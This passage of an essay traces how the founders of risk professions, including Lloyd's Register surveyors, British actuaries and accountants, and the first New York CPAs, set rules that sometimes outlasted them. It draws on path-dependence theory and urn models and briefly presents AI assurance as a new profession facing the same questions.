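# How the first members of a risk profession set its lasting rules, and what this means for AI assurance

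## What a risk profession is and how its early rules can persist

A risk profession is an occupation whose members judge how safe or sound something is so that others can rely on their judgment. Ship surveyors grade hulls for insurers, auditors examine company accounts for shareholders, industrial hygienists test the air workers breathe, and credit raters grade bonds for investors. The newest risk profession is AI assurance, the work of testing, evaluating and auditing AI systems and their makers. Its practitioners are now writing their first codes and registers.

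Most such occupations existed before they had formal entry rules. People already in the trade often wrote those rules, and often exempted themselves from them. For example, New York's 1896 law created the title of certified public accountant and an examination for it, but let accountants already in practice apply for the title without taking the examination.

Those accountants' exemption ended when they died, but their other decisions may have outlasted them. A profession's first entrants also tend to settle what its examination covers, who marks it and what counts as misconduct. These decisions can bind practitioners born decades later, or disappear within ten years. Why some early rules last is partly a historical question, to be answered case by case, and partly a theoretical one that sociologists and economists have studied since the 1960s.

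### Licences, certificates and exemptions

Sociologists call an occupation a profession when it claims a kind of work as its own, based on specialised and fairly abstract knowledge, and selects and disciplines its members. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is a standard account of how occupations win and lose such claims. Not every risk profession fits this definition well. Credit rating, for example, is done by companies, and no professional body decides who may work as a credit analyst.

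These occupations sell assurance. Someone other than the maker of a ship, a set of accounts or a piece of software judges it, and a third person can act on that judgement. Awkwardly, the person who relies on the judgement often does not pay for it. Under a client-pays arrangement, the party being assessed selects and pays the assessor.

Four terms for credentials are often confused. Licensure is a legal ban on doing the work without a licence. Certification gives a person a credential for having met a standard, but others may do the same work without it. Registration is entry on a list of recognised practitioners who accept a code of conduct. Accreditation is formal confirmation that an organisation, such as a laboratory or an inspection company, is competent to test, inspect or certify. Everyday titles do not always match these definitions. In the United States, registered nurses hold a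 licence, and states let only licensed certified public accountants sign audit opinions. Whatever the title, a credential is a licence if people can be prosecuted for working without it, and a certification if they only risk putting off customers.

A grandfather clause admits existing practitioners without the examination or training that later entrants must complete. The name comes from voting laws that southern US states passed around 1900, which excused men from literacy tests if they or their ancestors could vote before Black men gained that right. The clause is easier to defend in occupational licensing, because without it a new law would immediately put competent people out of work, and the first examiners cannot have passed the examination themselves. But the clause also admits incompetent practitioners, and economists have tried to measure how exempted practitioners compare with the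 rest.

The founding cohort consists of the practitioners already at work when the first formal rules take effect. Ratcheting occurs when members of a profession raise the requirements for newcomers but leave their own position unchanged.

### Path dependence and the urn

Path dependence is a process in which early events shape later outcomes because each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, noted that many scholars use the term more loosely, to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is hardly ever false. He reserved it for processes with increasing returns, in which each move along a path raises the relative benefit of staying on it and makes it harder to switch to a once-plausible alternative. Use of the term kept spreading, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained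 that it now covered almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns.

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the idea precise with an urn model that mathematicians had studied since 1923. In *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed him to it in 1981. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, repeating this until the urn is full.

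Hand's *History Matters* shows that if *k* of the first *r* draws were blue, the urn holds *k* + 1 blue balls out of *r* + 2, so the next draw has a (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2) chance of being blue. After a single blue draw, that chance is 2/3.

The present share of blue is also the best forecast of the final share. Suppose the urn holds two blue balls and one red. The next draw has a 2/3 chance of being blue, which would raise the share to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of being red, which would lower it to 1/2. The average of those results, weighted by their chances, is 2/3, the same as the present share. Each draw therefore changes the expected final share by as much as it changes the present share, and the size of the change depends on how many balls the urn already holds.

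| Balls in the urn (blue, red) | Expected final share of blue | After one more blue draw | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 |
| 50, 50 | 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 |
| 500, 500 | 50% | 50.05% | 0.05 |

Early draws also have more effect than later ones on which colour finishes in the majority. If the first draw is blue, blue has a 75 per cent chance of finishing ahead. When the colours are tied at 50 each, a blue draw raises that chance only from 50 to 54 per cent.

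Before the first draw, every final share of blue is equally likely, from almost none to almost all. After two draws, for instance, blue is equally likely to have been drawn zero, one or two times. Pierson remarks that someone who filled the urn a hundred times would probably see a hundred different results. Within each run, however, the share settles down and then hardly changes.

Arthur found this urn too narrow for his purposes, because the chance of adding a colour always equals its present share. He wanted the chance to be any function of the share, and in 1983 he published the theorems with two Soviet mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) credits the same generalisation to American probabilists who had reached it independently by 1980. The generalisation changes where the process can end. Hand works through a version with an S-shaped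 rule, under which the leading colour's chance of being added is greater than its share. A blue share of two thirds then gives blue an 84 per cent chance at the next draw instead of 67. An even split becomes unstable, and the urn soon fills with one colour. This is the mathematical model behind lock-in, the state in which an early choice persists because changing it has become costly, even if a better option is known.

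Both versions plausibly have counterparts among professions. Where several voluntary certificates compete and employers accept any of them, the market could settle into almost any split. But a statute that names one certificate gives it a bigger advantage than its market share alone would, and its rivals will tend to disappear.

Even so, a head start does not guarantee a win. Hand simulated the competition among three types of nuclear reactor ten times, with thirty draws in each run. The light-water design started with four balls and the other two with one each. Light water finished first in nine runs, with between 47 and 81 per cent of the total, and last in the other run, with 28 per cent.

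The urn model also leaves out the deliberate choices founders make, such as writing an exemption for themselves. Hand points out that his model includes no strategy, since future draws depend only on past draws.

### How a founding choice reproduces itself

Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology: high set-up costs, learning by use, coordination (a choice pays better when others make it too), and expectations that help bring about what people expect. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four, and Pierson added political authority. In a profession, these conditions operate through four mechanisms.

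The first examination board cannot consist of people who passed the examination, so it consists of the founders or their nominees. They set the questions, pass candidates who think as they do, and recruit their successors from among those candidates. This control matters especially to an occupation that sells an intangible service because, as Magali Sarfatti Larson explained in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), such an occupation cannot standardise the service itself and so standardises the people who supply it. Pierson treats this use of authority as a source of path dependence distinct from Arthur's four. People who can impose rules on others can write rules that add to their own power, and a small early advantage may widen until the losing side stops objecting openly. Historians therefore cannot assume that an undisputed syllabus has general support, since its opponents may have given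 up.

Schools then build their training around the first syllabus. The typewriter keyboard is the classic parallel. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a machine on which Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and over the next fifteen years better mechanisms removed the engineering reason for the layout. The industry standardised on it anyway. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used QWERTY from the start. Typists learned the layout they expected offices to have, and offices bought the machines they expected typists to know. Rearranging the keys was cheap and getting cheaper, while retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. Similarly, an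 examining body can reprint its syllabus in a week, but the textbooks, the lecturers' notes and what several thousand members have learned are much harder to change.

Laws and buyers cite the first credential. A legislature that wants audited accounts has to say whose audit counts, and it is easiest to name the body that already exists. Lenders and insurers copy the wording. The credential is then worth holding because other people ask for it, almost regardless of what it tests. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.net, describes the same behaviour among railway builders, who nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they were joining, even when their engineers favoured another. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) argues more generally that people who must coordinate without talking to each other fall back on precedent, which serves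 that purpose even if it began by accident. Statutes can also be hard to change because, as Pierson observes, politicians often deliberately make rules difficult to overturn, to bind opponents who may later take office.

Members also defend the entry requirements they had to meet. Sociologists discuss this under the heading of social closure, which means restricting an occupation's rewards to people who meet criteria set by insiders. Kim Weeden's *Why Do Some Occupations Pay More than Others?* (2002) distinguishes several ways closure can raise earnings. It can restrict the number of practitioners, increase demand for the service, steer that demand towards one occupation, or signal quality. Only the last is plainly good for the client. A member who spent three years on an examination has more than a sentimental reason to want the next generation to do the same. Pierson dislikes the phrase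 "sunk costs" here, because economists hold that sunk costs should not affect later choices, whereas a credential keeps benefiting its holder for as long as the rule stands.

The same interest makes it much easier to raise the entry requirements for newcomers than to lower them or re-examine existing members. Raising them makes existing members' title scarcer without burdening those members, whereas the other two changes would disadvantage them immediately. Members who sat the examination also have more invested in it than the exempted founders had, so the profession may defend a founding rule more strongly after the founders have gone.

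In *Social Structure and Organizations*, Stinchcombe (1965) observed that organisations founded in the same period resemble each other and may keep the resemblance for generations, because founders build with the labour, law and administrative technique of their day. Later writers named this imprinting. David gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which still has twelve regional banks, an arrangement that reflects the influence of banks and clearing houses in the financial centres of 1913. An imprint can survive through inertia alone, whereas path dependence in Pierson's sense requires something that keeps renewing the early choice.

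How often organisations last is less clear than the theory might suggest. Pierson reports a count by the sociologist Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that at some time enrolled at least one per cent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more after their founding. Pierson takes this as evidence of persistence, and ten is an impressive number over that span, but the other 30 had fallen below the threshold. Abbott's work offers one reason why a profession might decline similarly. Occupations compete for tasks, and a neighbouring occupation with a new technique can take over a profession's work and clients even if that profession has a strict entrance examination.

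### Does persistence show that something went wrong?

Stinchcombe gave several reasons why an old form might last. Interests and traditions may protect it, it may not face competition that would displace a worse form, or it may still be the most efficient form available. Two economists based the main objection to the whole literature on that last possibility.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. In the first, an early choice is hard to change but was as good as any other, as when a boy parts his hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later learn that another choice would have been better. They may regret the choice, but it was not inefficient, in the economists' view, because nobody could have done better at the time. In the third,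 people fail to take a better option that was both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that something has gone wrong only in this third case, which they call a remediable error and think is rare.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that when a loss is avoidable, someone can profit by preventing it. They use Arthur's numerical example, in which technology A gives its first adopter a return of 10 and technology B gives its first adopter a return of 4, although B becomes the better choice once there are many adopters. Arthur concludes that adopters will pick A one after another. Liebowitz and Margolis ask the reader to imagine A and B as two building sites, each with an owner who can collect rent. If 100 firms are going to settle, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones, and the owner of site B could spend up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore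 outbid A's, and the firms settle at the better site.

Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders as a historical case. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with longer playing times and outsold Betamax within months. By mid-1979 they led by more than two to one. Everyone gained from using the same format as everyone else, so Betamax's head start should have been decisive. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the keyboard story. David had repeated a claim that the US Navy recovered the cost of retraining typists on a rival layout within ten days. In an earlier article, they had argued that the keyboard's history does not support the charge of a costly mistake.

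David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that his critics had confused path dependence, which is a property of how a process unfolds, with market failure, which is a judgement about the result. He put this more sharply in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, where he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The distinction is sound, but the critics were responding to a claim David had made. His 1985 article says that competition drove the typewriter industry into "standardization on the wrong system".

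Pierson has the stronger answer, at least for institutions. He agrees that policymakers should care mostly about errors they can remedy, but says that scholars trying to explain a rule need not limit themselves to those errors. He also points out that the landowner's remedy depends on ownership. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital on the gains it would bring to the public. Political institutions seldom lose customers to a rival when they perform badly, and their performance is hard to measure. The drawbacks of reform also come early, while the benefits come late, when someone else is in office.

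How far this applies to professions probably depends on the credential. A private body can own a certificate, set its price and give it away to the first takers, much as the owner of site B would, so a better voluntary certificate has some chance against an entrenched one. The chance is smaller in assurance than it was in video recorders, because buyers could see how long a tape ran, whereas a person who relies on an audit may learn its quality only after a failure. An entrepreneur with a better examination cannot displace a licence without getting the law changed. Governments can change the law and make everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which he thinks scattered traders might never have managed, although he adds that switching costs were fairly low in that case.

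The objection is therefore compatible with the idea that founders' choices can last for reasons unrelated to merit. But it distinguishes the claim that a rule has lasted from the claim that its persistence did damage. Writers on professions easily confuse the two, and anyone who alleges damage has to prove it.

### Four questions for every case

1. Was there a live alternative? Somebody at the time must have proposed or practised a different rule: a rival society with a stricter examination, say, or a bill that failed. Without one, the founders may simply have done the only thing that anyone then knew how to do.

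2. Was the choice contingent? The first draw from the urn is pure chance. Founding rules rarely are, but some turned on a handful of votes or on who came to the meeting, while others would have come out the same under almost any founders. Comparison between places helps here. If ten jurisdictions arrived at one rule independently, a common cause is likelier than an accident that stuck.

3. What reinforced it? A claim of path dependence has to identify the examiners, schools, statutes or dues-paying members that kept the rule going, and show them at work. A rule that nothing renewed may have survived only because nobody pushed.

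4. Did it outlast known better options? This demands the most evidence: a date by which people knew of a better rule, and grounds for thinking that they could have adopted it for less than it was worth. Where that evidence is missing, a rule can be thoroughly path dependent and still have done no harm that anyone could have avoided.

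## Ship surveyors, actuaries and accountants in Britain, 1760 to 1900

Ship surveying is the oldest of the risk professions in this history, and its founders lost control of their rules within 75 years. In 1760 a group of marine insurers, or underwriters, who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed the Society for the Registry of Shipping. Insurers needed to know whether a hull was sound before they set a premium. Until then each had to inspect the ship himself or trust second-hand reports. From 1764 the Society printed a Register Book that graded ships. By 1775, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*, the book used capital letters for the hull and numbers for the equipment, so a ship in the best class for both was rated "A1".

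The Society paid its early surveyors out of subscriptions to its book and charged shipowners nothing, so the people who used the grades also paid for them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Technical staff of Lloyd's Register* quotes an in-house history that describes these surveyors as "retired sea-captains and the like". The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* (2019) explains that a committee of eleven, nearly all underwriters, ran the Society. Subscribers who showed their copy to an outsider risked a fine. Underwriters were therefore grading the ships of people they would later charge for insurance, in a book that most of those people could not see.

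### The rule of 1797 and the owners' revolt

In 1797 the committee fixed how long a ship could stay in the first class, based on where it was built. London-built ships got thirteen years and ships from other British ports got eight. A ship launched on the Thames in 1798 could stay in the first class until 1811, but an identical ship launched at Sunderland that year could stay only until 1806, even if its owner had looked after it better. The rule probably appealed to a committee with a handful of surveyors, since a clerk could apply it knowing only a ship's launch date and where it was built. But British yards outside London built more than 40 per cent of new ships in the year the rule was made, and even Canadian ships received better terms than theirs.

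Shipowners formed their own society and in 1799 published the Red Book, named for its cover, as a rival to the underwriters' register, the Green Book. The Red Book's preface complained that the underwriters had changed the system "without consulting the Subscribers at large" and called the new principle "perfectly erroneous".

The new Red Book did well at first. In 1800 it had 125 subscribers, compared with the Green Book's 233, and by 1801 it classed more vessels, although most ships appeared in both books. The underwriters who ran the Green Book withdrew some of their less contentious changes and in 1810 cut their price to match the Red Book's. Then both registers declined. In 1829 the underwriters admitted to average losses of £500 a year over two decades. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and £1,000 left, while the Red Book had 75 subscribers and its owners were paying its bills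 themselves. A committee of inquiry recommended a union, and in 1834 the two registers merged to form Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping.

The University of Oxford study concludes that competition had made classification less accurate, and critics at the time complained about inconsistent standards between ports and poor supervision of surveyors. But if the two books had been competing for owners' favour by giving high grades, the share of first-class ships should have risen. Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues (2025), in *The Lloyd's Register Archive*, analysed 901,081 register entries from 1809 to 1881 and found that the share of Red Book ships in the top class fell gradually up to 1833, while the share in the second class grew. An ageing fleet might explain that, and the Green Book printed no comparable totals. Still, neither book charged owners for a listing, so the publishers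 had little to gain from flattering them.

Of the three foundings in this section, the rule of 1797 most clearly had an alternative, because a rival was selling one within two years. It is harder to judge whether the rule was contingent. A committee with more northern shipowners would probably not have passed it, but nobody can reconstruct the debate because the Society's early records have disappeared, reputedly in the fire that destroyed the Royal Exchange in 1838. Very little reinforced the rule, since no school taught it, no statute cited it, and any subscriber could stop paying.

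The underwriters nevertheless agreed to terms only after 37 years and two near-bankruptcies. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to profit from correcting such an error, and the owners did try to correct it. But a register is worth more when everybody uses the same one, so a second book reduced the value of both. The merged register had 721 subscribers in its first year, about three times as many as the two books together in 1833. Each paid three guineas (a guinea was £1.05), whereas the Green Book had recently charged ten.

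### What the merger of 1834 settled

The new committee had eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. It kept the name Lloyd's over the objections of shipowners, who thought it implied that the underwriters were still in charge. It dropped the preference for London. The new system was based on surveys, but Wilcox and colleagues stress that it still partly tied a ship's class to its age.

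The merger also changed who paid for the Register. Regular surveys cost more than subscriptions could cover, and the government refused to help, so the Register began to earn most of its income from surveys sold to owners. It banned surveyors from taking any fee or gift for themselves, on pain of instant dismissal. By 1896 Lloyd's Register warned in the book's key to symbols that a ship could lose its class if fees went unpaid. Shipowners had objected to a system run by the insurers who relied on it, and the settlement made them both committee members and paying customers. Owners and shipyards still pay for classification in 2026.

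The first surveyors did not last nearly as well. In 1834 the Register appointed 63 of them. Thirteen were full-time salaried officers, and the other 50 worked in smaller ports, where they could keep other business. There was no examination, so the committee relied on testimonials and often chose local men. Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, traced several of them. John Brunton of Sunderland was a shipbuilder who had almost gone bankrupt the year before. John Oakshott of Portsmouth went on trading in coal while he surveyed. A surveyor at Plymouth left shares in vessels to his wife in 1840, although the rules forbade him to own any.

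Employment records used by Jones show that most of the Register's first generation of surveyors stayed in one port throughout their time in the job. Systematic rotation began only around 1850, although institutional histories tend to say that the Register moved surveyors from port to port from the start to keep them independent. Henry Boolds, for example, joined in London in 1855 on £150 a year, moved four times in the next three decades, and finished on £700. Most of the founding cohort had left by the time rotation began. Of fifteen surveyors in a random sample of recruits from the 1830s, only two still worked for the Register in 1850. The sample is small and age must account for some departures, but Jones found that most of those hired in 1834 had resigned or been dismissed.

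David Crighton had surveyed ships at Dundee for 21 years when, in 1855, the committee decided that the port needed someone with the skills of a modern shipwright. More than fifty shipowners met to defend him and sent a deputation to London, but the committee replaced him with a full-time surveyor on £300 a year. Crighton was an employee, so no grandfather clause protected him. A members' society would have found it much harder to remove him, because men like him would have had votes.

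After 1834 the Register gained support that the rule of 1797 had lacked. Parliament made tests of anchor cables compulsory in 1864, to specifications the Register had already written, and in 1890 turned the Register's rule against overloading into law. Many countries excused ships with a Lloyd's class from government inspection. By 1888 the Register classed 58 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. It was strong enough to adapt slowly. It refused to class a steel-hulled ship in 1863, a year after Liverpool underwriters had started a rival book for iron vessels, and it took over that rival in 1885. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *History of Lloyd's Register's Classification Committee*, the committee it appointed in 1837 is still the only body that can grant or withdraw a class, and shipowners and underwriters still sit on it.

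### Actuaries admit themselves, 1848

An actuary calculates what a life insurer must charge, and how much it must hold in reserve, to pay future claims. In July 1848 a group of actuaries met to adopt a constitution for an Institute of Actuaries. The constitution provided for Fellows, who would pay three guineas a year, and Associates, who would pay one. Later candidates for fellowship would have to pass an examination, but all existing actuaries were eligible without one.

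*The Institute of Actuaries* (1848), an article in the Freemasons' Quarterly Review, defends this exemption with unusual frankness. It saw little value in the examination, except that it might make young men study, because it held that the managers of insurance companies were too sharp to hire an incompetent actuary. The argument has some force, since a life office employed its actuary and could watch him work for years, whereas an underwriter had seldom seen the ship. But policyholders had the most at stake, and they might wait forty years to learn whether the actuary's sums were right, with no way to check them.

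The minutes record one real challenge to the founders. A Mr Ryley wanted the organising committee, before going further, to ask outsiders, including the Registrar General and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whether an institute was a good idea and on what basis to form it. The Freemasons' Quarterly Review reports that nobody seconded him. The meeting then widened the eligibility clause to cover actuaries "in the service of government". That October the Institute elected John Finlaison, a government actuary, as its first president.

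The founders also decided what their successors would have to know. A Mr Hampton moved to strike "book-keeping and office routine" from the examination, arguing that an actuary did not need it. The Freemasons' Quarterly Review records that he lost. Men who would never take the examination themselves voted on its contents, and Larson's account of professions would predict this control over successors.

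The exemption from examination lasted only about two years, although unexamined actuaries remained in practice for decades. *Happy birthday to us*, a history by the present Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), says that the first Fellows were elected and that from 1850 candidates earned fellowship by passing a series of examinations. Nothing suggests that the exemption was nearly rejected. Ryley, the only person who asked for outside advice, found no supporters, and almost any group of working actuaries would presumably have voted to admit themselves. The examinations outlasted the exemption because each generation of examined Fellows set the papers for the next.

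Another early division lasted much longer than the exemption. Scottish actuaries had run their own association for years before 1848, as one of them told the founding meeting. In January 1856 a group of them left the Institute and formed the Faculty of Actuaries in Edinburgh. The two bodies often worked together but did not merge until 2010, so a profession with largely the same techniques on both sides of the border had two qualifying bodies for 154 years. How much harm this did is unclear. The merged body had over 32,000 members in 2023 (IFoA, 2023), and more than half of them were outside the United Kingdom, where a border between England and Scotland can have mattered little.

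### The Scottish accountants

Edinburgh's accountants received a royal charter in 1854, Glasgow's in 1855 and Aberdeen's in 1867. Members could call themselves chartered accountants and put "CA" after their names. The charters did not stop anyone else from working as an accountant, so the title was a certification in the terms used here.

Edinburgh's accountants were respectable before they received a charter in 1854. Lee (2021) reconstructed the careers of 124 accountants working there in 1834 and found a structured, mature community twenty years before it had any formal organisation. Kedslie (1987), in *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Formation and Policies of Professional Accounting Bodies*, attributed the creation of the profession to bankruptcy. Scottish accountants earned much of their living administering insolvent debtors' estates, and in the early 1850s proposals to reform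 the law threatened to take that work away. She questioned two older explanations, that industrialisation created the profession or that company law did. The Companies Act that one writer had singled out dates from 1862, eight years after the Edinburgh charter. Like Kedslie, Walker, in *The Genesis of Professional Organization in Scotland*, begins with the defects of the Scottish insolvency system, and treats the new societies as a response to a specific threat.

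The sociologist Keith Macdonald had described the same events as a case of social closure. Kedslie and a colleague, Richard Briston, accused him of ignoring bankruptcy law. In *Professional Formation*, Macdonald replied that he had mentioned it four times, and agreed that the accountants had a strong and specific reason to seek incorporation between 1852 and 1855. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because a threat to the accountants' income explains why they organised when they did, while closure explains the form their organisation took. Hugh Willmott's *Organising the Profession* (1986) went further and treated the British accountancy bodies as mainly political organisations that define and advance their members' interests.

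The older reading is that the charters protected the public. The English charter of 1880, which followed the Scottish ones, was meant to give the community "a class of persons well qualified" for responsible work. *Bankrupt accountants and lawyers* gives this reading some support. It examines 135 Scottish accountants who went bankrupt between 1855 and 1904, and finds that they typically did not belong to a professional body. Chartered accountants were therefore probably less likely to fail than other accountants, but this may be simply because the societies admitted people with money.

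*Certified Public Accountants* (Scott, 1910), a bulletin for Wisconsin legislators, sets out the terms on which each society admitted apprentices.

| Society | Apprenticeship | Apprenticeship fee | Admission fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edinburgh | 5 years | 100 guineas | 100 guineas |
| Glasgow | 4 years | none | 50 guineas |
| Aberdeen | 5 years | 25 guineas | 40 guineas |

All three societies used the same examining board and conferred the same title, but the title cost four times as much in Edinburgh as in Glasgow. The extra 150 guineas can have had little to do with what a candidate knew. A society mainly concerned with supplying the public with competent accountants would have had no obvious reason to charge so much. The fees make more sense as a way to restrict entry, although the examinations did test knowledge. Apprentices sat a preliminary paper in general knowledge, an intermediate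 one after at least a year, and a final one that covered Scots law, political economy and actuarial science. They also had to attend a university class in law.

Glasgow's council could also admit accountants who had never served an apprenticeship, if they were of good standing and had practised for at least ten years. This was still the rule when Scott wrote, more than half a century after the charter, so it was no longer a concession to the founding cohort. It let the council choose which established competitors to admit.

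The societies also had to defend the title "chartered accountant". In 1893 the Edinburgh society won a court case confirming that only members of a chartered society could use it in Scotland. The societies defended the title's prestige too. McKinstry, in *From colonial reciprocity to international supremacy*, argues that Scottish accountants first claimed their qualification was better than all others during the crisis of 1853, and that the Scottish institute has maintained the claim ever since. If he is right, a claim first made to save accountants' bankruptcy work has outlasted that problem by more than a century.

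### England: one institute, then a rival

English accountants obtained their charter on 11 May 1880, when several older societies combined as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Recruits normally served three to five years under articles, a formal contract of apprenticeship, and passed examinations. *The Forgotten Accounting Association* (Romeo and Kyj, 1998) lists the exam subjects, which included Latin and the classics as well as bookkeeping, bankruptcy and business law. The Latin requirement screened recruits by the kind of school they had attended, although Latin did not help them find false entries in a ledger.

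The Institute excused from examination anyone who had practised continuously for ten years. Scott gave this as the current rule in 1910, taking the description from a legal encyclopaedia. Unlike a true grandfather clause, which expires with the people it was written for, a ten-year rule without a closing date keeps admitting people for as long as they can practise outside the Institute, as anyone in England could.

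The exemption also excluded clerks, accountants in public service and practitioners with fewer than ten years in practice, and in 1885 some of those left out founded the Society of Accountants and Auditors. It was a company under the ordinary Companies Acts, without a royal charter. It accepted the principal clerks of public accountants, and accountants employed by banks, corporations or the government. Its original members took no examination, and neither did anyone who was in practice on the last day of 1895, so the concession covered people who started work up to ten years after the Society was founded. A new body that has to compete for members has good reason to admit people without an examination for longer. The Society's members became known as "incorporated accountants", a title the courts would also protect.

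Exemptions for existing practitioners therefore appeared in London in 1848, 1880 and 1885, and American states were writing similar waivers by the time Scott collected the British ones. This pattern suggests a common cause. The terms of the exemptions varied, however, and these differences mattered more than the pattern. The actuaries' exemption closed after about two years, the Society's covered a decade, and the Institute's apparently had no closing date.

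The founders of these accountancy bodies also chose not to admit women, and hardly anyone in their own ranks objected. Mary Harris Smith, who ran her own accountancy practice in London, applied to the English Institute in 1891, which gave it a real chance to change the rule, but it turned her down. Apprenticeship reinforced the rule, because a recruit first had to find a member willing to take her on. The rule ended when Parliament passed the Sex Disqualification (Removal) Act of 1919, which made it unlawful to bar women from such bodies. The Institute admitted Smith in 1920, and the first woman joined a Scottish chartered society in 1923. This is the clearest example here of a founding rule that did avoidable harm, since the Institute could have admitted Smith in 1891 without losing anything it could reasonably value.

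Other founding choices have survived. When Scott wrote, Parliament had before it a bill to require every public accountant to register, but neither that bill nor any later one created a general licence. Anyone in Britain can still offer services as an accountant, although the law reserves company audits for registered auditors. Examinations and supervised training remain the normal way to become a chartered accountant.

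The profession also remains divided into separate bodies, though the divisions have changed. In 1910 the United Kingdom had five chartered accountancy bodies, three of them Scottish, as well as the Society. The three Scottish bodies merged in 1951, and members of the Society joined the chartered institutes in 1957. Meanwhile, accountants in other specialisms formed bodies that gained their own charters, so by 2024 six chartered bodies were training accountants in the United Kingdom. Members have tended to vote down larger mergers. In 1970 members of the English Institute rejected a plan to unite six bodies, and in 1989 Scottish members refused to merge with the English. The Scottish members had much the same reason to refuse as in 1893, since they had earned a title that fewer people held and a merger would have made them share it. The most recent merger was in Ireland, where the chartered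 institute absorbed a smaller body, CPA Ireland, in September 2024.

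## American public accountants exempt themselves, 1896 to 1940

The first American law on public accountancy took effect in New York on 17 April 1896. W. Sanders Davies, an accountant in New York City, printed its five short sections in full in *Accountancy; Accountants' department; Profession of accountancy; State Board of Examiners* (Banking Law Journal, 1896). He thought the act had put accountancy where it belonged, among the professions. Like the Scottish charters, the act protected a title, but the state granted this one, and public officials would decide who could use it.

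### The act, clause by clause

Section 1 created the title "certified public accountant" and the initials CPA. Holders had to be over 21 and of good moral character, to live or do business in New York, and to have a certificate from the regents of the University of the State of New York, the board that supervises education across the state. They also had to be American citizens or to have declared that they would become citizens. The citizenship requirement mattered because British firms already did important work in the city. Webster (1937) found in *Public Accountancy in the United States* that Price Waterhouse and a firm with Deloitte's name were certifying accounts for New York share offerings in 1890.

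Only certificate holders could use the title or the initials, and section 4 made it a misdemeanour for anyone else to do so. The work stayed open to everyone, so an accountant who never applied for a certificate could go on auditing for the same clients. The Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896) predicted that accountants without the title would get no more business than medical quacks. An editorial printed with Davies's article expected a full ban on uncertified practice to follow, as in law and medicine. *College Education As a Requirement for Public Accountants in New York State* (1946) points out that, half a century after the act, the state still had no law reserving public accounting for CPAs.

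Section 2 required the regents to make rules for an examination and let them appoint three examiners. The regents could charge only what the examinations cost, so New York could not use a high fee to keep people out, as Edinburgh's accountants could. They could also revoke a certificate after a hearing. The most durable provision required every examiner after 1897 to be a certified public accountant. The regents would still choose the examiners, but only from people they had already certified, either by waiver or on earlier examiners' marks.

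Section 3, the grandfather clause, let the regents "in their discretion" waive the examination for anyone who had practised in New York as a public accountant for more than a year before the act and who applied in writing within a year of its passage. The English chartered institute asked for ten years of practice. The New York clause also required applicants to have practised on their own account. A clerk who had spent ten years doing audits for an employer therefore had to sit the examination, while an employer who had opened an office thirteen months before the act could apply for a waiver.

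### Two societies and three examiners

Two rival societies had wanted the law. The Institute of Accounts, founded in 1882, admitted bookkeepers and business people as well as accountants in public practice, and tested applicants from the start. Romeo and Kyj found that the early tests were mostly "social chats", but candidates for the higher grades later faced a proper examination. The American Association of Public Accountants, founded in 1887, was for accountants in public practice. It took seven years to get past forty members, at a time when some of the Institute's meetings drew more people than that.

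Institute members put "C.A." or "F.I.A." after their names, and British chartered accountants complained that the public would confuse these initials with their own. Members of the American Association complained too, although they also used initials. Melvil Dewey, the regents' secretary, replied that the letters meant only that the user belonged to a society, and that he was working on a law to restrict their use.

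The societies nevertheless cooperated on the bill. Charles Sprague, a former president of the Institute, drafted it, and a version introduced in 1895 failed in the state senate. The next year Frank Broaker, vice president of the American Association, spoke for it before committees of both houses. He had a personal reason to support it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Institute Receives Papers From First CPA* (1998), in 1893 he had sued a client who thought his work was worth $1 an hour instead of the $3 he charged. Broaker won, but believed that such disputes would continue until the state recognised accountants as professionals. The New York Clearing House and almost every bank in the state endorsed the bill.

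The regents appointed Sprague, Broaker and Charles Waldo Haskins as the first examiners. Sprague was president of a savings bank. Haskins, a founder of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, also belonged to the Institute, so the Institute had two seats and the American Association had one. According to the American Accounting Association's *Charles Waldo Haskins*, he became the first president of both the examining board and the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, a new body for holders of the title.

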